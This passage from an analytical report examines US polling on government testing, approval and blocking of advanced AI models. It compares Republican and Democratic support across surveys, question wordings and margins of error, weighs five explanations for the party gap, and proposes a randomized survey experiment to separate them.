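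That leaves two questions: why most Republicans want a government check despite their party's usual suspicion of regulators, and why their support is sometimes higher than Democrats' and sometimes lower.

### Seven questions to the same voters

The most detailed recent figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, just before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The institute is not a neutral pollster. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, its report on an earlier survey, describes its mission as channeling public feeling about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". But it publishes the full wording of its questions, and most of its policy questions included an argument against the proposal.

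| Proposal | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing of advanced models before release | 65% | 56% | Republicans +9 |
| Formal safety review before release | 66% | 64% | Republicans +2 |
| Required review instead of voluntary review | 62% | 70% | Democrats +8 |
| Review like that for new drugs instead of "light-touch oversight" | 64% | 76% | Democrats +12 |
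| Shared safety standards with other countries | 49% | 55% | Democrats +6 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI instead of no regulation | 56% | 73% | Democrats +17 |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 72% | 61% | Republicans +11 |

The first four rows describe similar policies. Republican support for them stays between 62 and 66 percent, while Democratic support ranges from 56 to 76 percent. The wording therefore changes the gap between the parties mainly by changing Democratic support.

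Two differences in the questions may explain this. The testing question began by describing what "the federal government has been working with major AI companies" to do, which in June 2026 meant the Trump administration, and the formal review question mentioned White House officials. The institute also asked people whether they supported or opposed those two proposals, but for required review and drug-style review it made them choose between two approaches. The alternative to drug-style review was to rely mostly on the companies' own tests and step in "mainly after problems occur", which may have put off Democrats in particular.

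The format cannot be the whole explanation. The institute also asked people whether they supported or opposed a bill in Congress that would make companies run safety tests before release, and 72 percent in each party supported it. Support for the bill was 16 points higher than support for testing by the current government among Democrats, but only seven points higher among Republicans.

Chance could account for several of the gaps in the table. The poll included only about 340 Republicans and 350 Democrats. For two random samples of 340 people with support near 65 percent, the 95 percent margin on the difference is

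1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 340) ≈ 7.2 points.

Weighting makes the margin of error larger. The institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for its whole sample, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. Scaling up the margin for the gap between the parties by the same ratio brings it to almost ten points. Only the gaps on drug-style review, the temporary ban and export controls are larger than that. The nine-point Republican lead on government testing is slightly smaller, and a two-point lead is well within the margin.

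Some of the apparent difference between the parties may be a difference between men and women. Women made up 64 percent of the Democrats and 47 percent of the Republicans. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the poll, 65 percent of women were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47 percent of men.

Wording can greatly change Republicans' answers on other subjects, such as international cooperation. In February 2026, University of Maryland researchers asked a short question without counterarguments, and 78 percent of Republicans favored working toward an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI. The AI Policy Institute's question about shared standards included the objection that China might continue without restrictions, and 49 percent of Republicans were in favor. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate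 with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and about six in ten Republicans chose to act independently. The three proposals are not identical, but a politician could cite any of these results as the Republican view of international cooperation.

### Which polls asked about a power to stop a release

None of the institute's June questions specified what would happen to a model that did badly in its review, so a voter could support every kind of testing in the table and still want the developer to make the final decision. Four other surveys included questions about something closer to a veto.

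The institute ran one of them, a poll of 1,228 people, on January 19–21, 2025, as Trump returned to office. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 74 percent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats preferred a system requiring companies to meet safety standards and get approval from a government board before deployment.

This is the most direct evidence on approval of advanced models, but the option combined the board with safety standards, so respondents who wanted the standards but not the board could not say so. In June 2026 the institute asked respondents to choose between mandatory guardrails without a board and no regulation, and 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats chose the guardrails. Removing the board made little difference to Republicans, who may not mind it or may have paid it little attention.

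The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people background and arguments from both sides before asking for their opinion. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it asked about a proposal to test AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use". This is an approval rule in the strict sense, and 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats favored it. The rule would cover a bank's loan software but not a frontier model used to find software flaws.

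Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10, 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. It asked whether the government should have authority to delay a release if national security experts had found a serious cyber or biological threat. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults on June 18–19, while Anthropic's models were offline, about authority to block a system "found to pose a risk".

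| Survey | Power that people judged | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Approval by a government board, combined with safety standards | 74% | 74% |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | Refusal of decision-making AI that fails a test | 84% | 81% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Delay of a model that experts have found to be a serious threat | 81% | Not asked |
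| Verasight, June 2026 | Block on a system found to pose a risk | 80% | 83% |

The last two questions are about cases where someone has already found the danger, so they measure support for a power to prohibit a release, like the one in the Romney bill, more than support for an approval rule, which also delays harmless models.

Verasight also gave people no "unsure" option, which raises the percentages on both sides. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 66 percent of Republicans supported formal review and 18 percent opposed it. Leaving out the unsure raises that 66 percent to 79, almost the same as Verasight's 80. Much of the gap between the two polls could therefore come from whether people were offered an "unsure" option.

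### A question with two ways to say yes

The Morning Consult poll also asked how the government should approach risky AI systems, but the answers are a poor guide to support for approval. Half of the Republicans chose a review "like how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates new medications". The statement that the government "must approve AI systems as safe and secure" before release was chosen by 41 percent, and 9 percent chose "neither".

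The 91 percent of Republicans who chose one of the first two answers did not necessarily all want approval. The answers overlap because the FDA approves drugs, but someone who chose the FDA answer may have been thinking of tests without a veto. A voter who preferred voluntary testing could choose only "neither".

An earlier question had also offered the same 750 people voluntary testing or no testing standards, and 216 chose one of those two options. The later question left them out, and only 69 people answered "neither." At least 147 people who had not wanted a legal requirement for testing therefore picked one of the later question's two pro-regulation answers. The 71 percent who chose testing "required by law" in the earlier question are a better measure of Republican support for binding rules.

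### Whether Republican voters oppose other AI rules

None of the surveys here shows the same Republicans supporting approval but rejecting most other AI rules, as we would expect if approval were a special case. In the June 2026 poll, Republicans also favored whistleblower protection (70 percent), cybersecurity requirements for developers (71 percent) and a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (83 percent). More Republicans supported shared international standards than opposed them (49 percent to 33).

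Republican voters had been similarly favorable two years earlier. The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered deepfakes, decision-making software, a new federal agency and international agreements. Even the proposal least popular with Republicans, which would require companies to tell the government on request how they had trained their AI, had the support of 67 percent of them.

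Republicans tend to be less enthusiastic than Democrats in some of these surveys. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025) put 18 proposals to 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York. Conservative-leaning people gave supportive answers 67 percent of the time, and liberal-leaning people 80 percent. Every proposal except slowing the overall pace of AI development won a majority of the whole sample. Those three states lean Democratic, but the Institute for Family Studies (2026), which has campaigned against preemption, surveyed people nationally and in states such as Kentucky, Louisiana and Utah, and also concluded that most Americans support robust regulation.

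Other polls asked about AI regulation in general. According to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favored regulating AI in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. In June and July, 58 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats said too little. Annenberg used a probability-based panel, so its sample is more trustworthy than one drawn from people who signed up to take surveys.

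The strongest opposition to AI regulation therefore comes from party leaders, not most Republican voters. The two groups differ most clearly on state laws, which Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have repeatedly tried to override. Only 20 percent of Republicans in the June poll would bar states from regulating AI, and another 47 percent would let states act until Congress passes a law. Those voters might accept a federal safety law that overrides state laws, but not a ban on state rules with nothing to replace them.

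Some Republican voters agree with the party's leaders. In the Annenberg survey, two in five Republicans saw no need for the government to do more (31 percent thought it had done about the right amount and 9 percent thought it had done too much). But not every Republican officeholder opposes regulation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and found Republicans moving toward majority support for regulation, though still less supportive than Democrats.

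The support may also be shallower than the percentages suggest. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 83 percent of Republicans found it convincing that the government should prevent harm from AI as it does with drugs. But 73 percent also found it convincing that the tests would give federal bureaucrats "excessive power", and 69 percent that the private sector could handle the risks faster. People who find both sides convincing could change their minds if opponents campaigned against an actual bill.

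### Worry about AI in both parties

People who think AI is dangerous want rules for it, whatever their party, and Republicans are about as worried as Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, while political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people which policy they preferred in pairs of invented policies that differed at random in three features. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority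 to self-regulation by companies.

This is good evidence that voters do not need left-wing views to want AI regulation. But the findings on ideology combine seven countries, and right-wing voters in Brazil or Germany are not the same as Republicans. A difference between the American parties could disappear in the average.

General worry could explain why most Republicans want a check, but it cannot explain why their support is higher than Democrats' on some questions and lower on others, since their level of worry did not change between questions.

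### National security

Republicans may accept government review because they see dangerous AI as a matter of defense, which they consider a proper job for the federal government. The AI Policy Institute's poll is partly consistent with this explanation. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls and testing for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They were also more likely, by six points, to support cybersecurity rules meant to keep foreign governments out.

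But security language did not always have that effect. The institute also asked whether the government should focus on helping companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing models for "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or threats to critical infrastructure". Review was the choice of 74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. In another question, 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans ranked keeping AI from America's enemies above freedom for developers.

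Republicans also support tests that have little to do with defense. The Maryland proposal concerned software that might break rules, leak private data or treat some groups unfairly, and it won more Republican support than any of the institute's questions on testing or review. Most Republican voters seem to support testing without a security argument, though such an argument may make the idea easier for Republican politicians to defend.

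The Morning Consult poll is weak evidence on this point because of the order of its questions. Before answering any question about policy, respondents rated how concerned they were that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI, and 83 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Everyone then judged testing with that threat in mind, and no comparison group skipped the first question.

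### Distrust of large technology companies

Republicans who distrust government may distrust Big Tech as much or more. In the Morning Consult poll, 82 percent agreed that "Big Tech companies" developing powerful AI should not police themselves. That wording invites agreement, but opinion has also shifted on a more balanced question. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters on June 12–15, 2026. When asked which was the greater threat to the country's future, 52 percent chose Big Tech and 47 percent chose big government. In 2019, 58 percent chose big government and 35 percent chose Big Tech.

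Republicans were split evenly in 2026, but very conservative voters still named big government by an 11-point margin. Distrust of technology companies might therefore lead many Republicans to accept a regulator they would otherwise oppose. It probably has less effect on the most conservative voters, who matter in Republican primaries.

Changes in opinion since 2024 count against distrust of AI companies as an explanation for Republican leads over Democrats. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly fell from 60 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2026. Among Democrats it rose from 59 to 65 percent. The Axios Harris poll described by The Washington Times (2026) also found that Republicans' views of AI companies were improving and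 Democrats' were getting worse. If distrust drove the party gap, the Democrats' lead on testing should have grown over those two years, but it shrank in the Maryland surveys.

### Drug approval as a familiar model

People who know that the government tests medicines before sale may find it natural to treat AI the same way. The 2025 Maryland survey gives this some support. The argument for treating AI like new drugs and chemicals convinced 83 percent of Republicans, while an opposing argument, which included the claim that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs", convinced 65 percent.

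Mentioning drugs did not raise Republican support in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Republican support was 64 percent for review modeled on drug approval, 66 percent for formal review and 62 percent for required review, differences well within the margin of error. Democratic support was highest when the question mentioned drugs. If anything, the comparison seems to appeal more to Democrats, though the alternatives offered could also explain that.

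The Maryland surveys suggest the opposite. In 2025, before answering, respondents read that the test would resemble the government's testing of drugs, and 84 percent of Republicans favored it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 78 percent of Republicans favored it in February 2026, when people were asked a short question without the briefing or the arguments. Democratic support hardly changed, from 81 to 82 percent. The drug comparison may have raised Republican support in 2025, but so may the other background respondents read, or Republicans may have changed their minds between the surveys.

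### Cues from President Trump

Many voters have no settled opinion on frontier AI and may follow a politician they trust. In the Morning Consult poll, 77 percent of Republicans supported testing after reading that President Trump was considering it, and 89 percent agreed with his remark that AI needed some safeguards. Writing for the poll's sponsor in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco presented the results as strong Republican alignment with Trump.

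Every respondent saw Trump's name, so the poll cannot show that it caused any of this support. Support was just as high in questions that left him out, including 85 percent for independent audits. When another question asked respondents to choose between two of his advisers, only 12 percent sided with David Sacks, who said "We've got to let the private sector cook", and 71 percent sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to "make sure that things stay safe". The wording probably favored Bessent, because only his quote mentioned safety and the pollster described Sacks as a former official.

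The timing also makes it unlikely that Republicans were simply following Trump. Three quarters of them backed an approval board in January 2025, in the same days that he repealed the Biden order. In June 2026, about a week after he signed an order that kept testing voluntary, 62 percent of Republicans preferred required review and 24 percent preferred voluntary review.

A politician's name can still change Republican answers. Verasight asked half its sample about a proposal by "a Senator" to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund, and told the other half that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republican support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it. Pollsters assigned the versions at random, so this is much better evidence that a politician's name affects answers than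 the Trump questions are. The result suggests that a testing bill could lose Republican voters if they saw it as a Democratic project, but it does not show how many would follow Trump if he campaigned against approval.

### Trust in whoever holds power

Republicans may be more willing to give the government power over AI while a Republican is president, and Democrats less willing. Pew's surveys found a large change in trust consistent with this explanation. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, the shares were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats.

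The Maryland surveys make it possible to check whether support for particular rules changed in the same way.

| Proposal | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2025 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2025 | Democrats 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before decision-making AI goes into use | 76% | 84% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 82% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 74% | 82% | 73% | 82% | 78% | 77% |
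| Disclosure of training data to the government | 67% | 77% | – | 81% | 76% | – |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 83% | 85% | 86% | 78% | 83% |
| Labels on public deepfakes | 83% | 83% | 89% | 85% | 81% | 88% |

Between 2024 and 2025, a 12-point Democratic lead in support for tests became a three-point Republican lead. The 2025 survey had only 1,202 respondents, so the three-point lead could easily be chance, but the 15-point swing probably is not. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Republican support also grew by eight points for audits and ten for disclosure. Tests, audits and disclosure all let federal officials look inside companies' AI programs. Republican support did not change for the two deepfake rules, which need much less of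 that scrutiny.

This is the best evidence for the explanation, but the 2024 survey sampled registered voters and the 2025 survey sampled all adults. Democratic support fell for every proposal in the table, including the deepfake rules, and the change of sample could explain this as much as the change of president.

The 2026 results fit less well, because Trump was still president but Republican support for tests and audits fell back to about its 2024 level and Democrats regained a small lead. The shorter questions may explain the change. In Iowa, where the Program for Public Consultation asked the same short question in May and June, the parties were nearly level at 81 and 82 percent.

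The AI Policy Institute's polls contain another possible sign of the same effect. In January 2025, 48 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats wanted Congress to permanently establish in law the AI Safety Institute, which was set up under Biden. By June 2026, after the Trump administration had renamed it CAISI, 66 percent of Republicans and 67 percent of Democrats supported this. But the new name dropped the word "safety", and the 2026 question emphasized cyberattacks, bioweapons and foreign AI, so a security framing could have produced the rise in Republican support.

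Most Republicans still lack confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively, so trust in the current government cannot explain why most of them want required review. If Pew's sample and the AI Policy Institute's were alike, at least 23 percent of Republicans and 44 percent of Democrats would prefer required review despite lacking that confidence.

Verasight's results during the dispute with Anthropic support the same conclusion. In a disagreement over AI safety between the government and a company, 52 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats would give the government the final say. Republicans stood out only when Verasight asked whom people trusted to judge Anthropic's model, and they preferred the government by 38 percent to 9. Partisan trust seems to affect opinions about a particular official decision more than opinions about whether the government should have the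 power to decide.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these surveys tested any of the five explanations by randomly varying a question about approval. Indirect evidence suggests that the gap between the parties changes partly because of voters' trust in whoever holds power, and counts against the idea that Republican support comes from Trump's cues. The effects of security language, the label "Big Tech" and the drug comparison are untested, because the questions that used them also differed in other ways.

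A better survey would describe the same basic policy to every respondent, in which developers may not release their most capable models until a federal agency approves them. It would then vary five details of the policy, each independently and at random.

| Explanation | Half of the sample reads | The other half reads |
|---|---|---|
| National security | The agency would look for help with foreign cyberattacks and biological weapons | The agency would look for errors that could cause deaths in hospitals |
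| Distrust of technology companies | The rule would apply to "Big Tech companies" | The rule would apply to "American AI developers" |
| Familiar model | The process would resemble FDA approval of new drugs | No comparison |
| Trump's cues | President Trump has said that AI needs some safeguards | No mention of Trump |
| Trust in whoever holds power | The agency would start work in 2027, under the current administration | The agency would start work in 2029, under the next administration |

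Five details with two versions each make 32 combinations, but researchers would not need a large group for each one. They could measure the effect of the drug comparison by comparing everyone who read it with everyone who did not, because the other details would balance out between the two groups. If about 70 percent of Republicans favor approval, a survey of about 2,600 Republicans would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point effect, before any allowance for weighting. The AI Policy Institute's June poll had less than one-seventh as many Republicans. With an equal number of Democrats, the survey could also detect a difference of about seven points between how Republicans and Democrats reacted to a detail.

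A detail can explain the gap between the parties only if it affects their support differently. If the FDA comparison raised support by six points among both Republicans and Democrats, it would help explain why approval is popular but not why one party likes it more. If a 2029 start lowered Republican support and raised Democratic support, that would be strong evidence that the gap depends on trust in whoever holds power.

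The same people should also answer questions about a disclosure law, limits on biased hiring software and state regulation, to show whether anyone supports approval but none of the other measures. Some should be told that approval would delay each new model by 90 days and might let Chinese developers catch up. Existing polls mention slower innovation but not the length of the delay, so they cannot show how long a delay Republican voters would accept.

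If the president's party changes in 2029, researchers could test its role more directly by asking the same people the same question before and after the change. Annenberg already re-interviews its panel, and 1,241 people answered both of its 2026 surveys. Annenberg would need to add a question about government approval of AI models while Trump is still in office.
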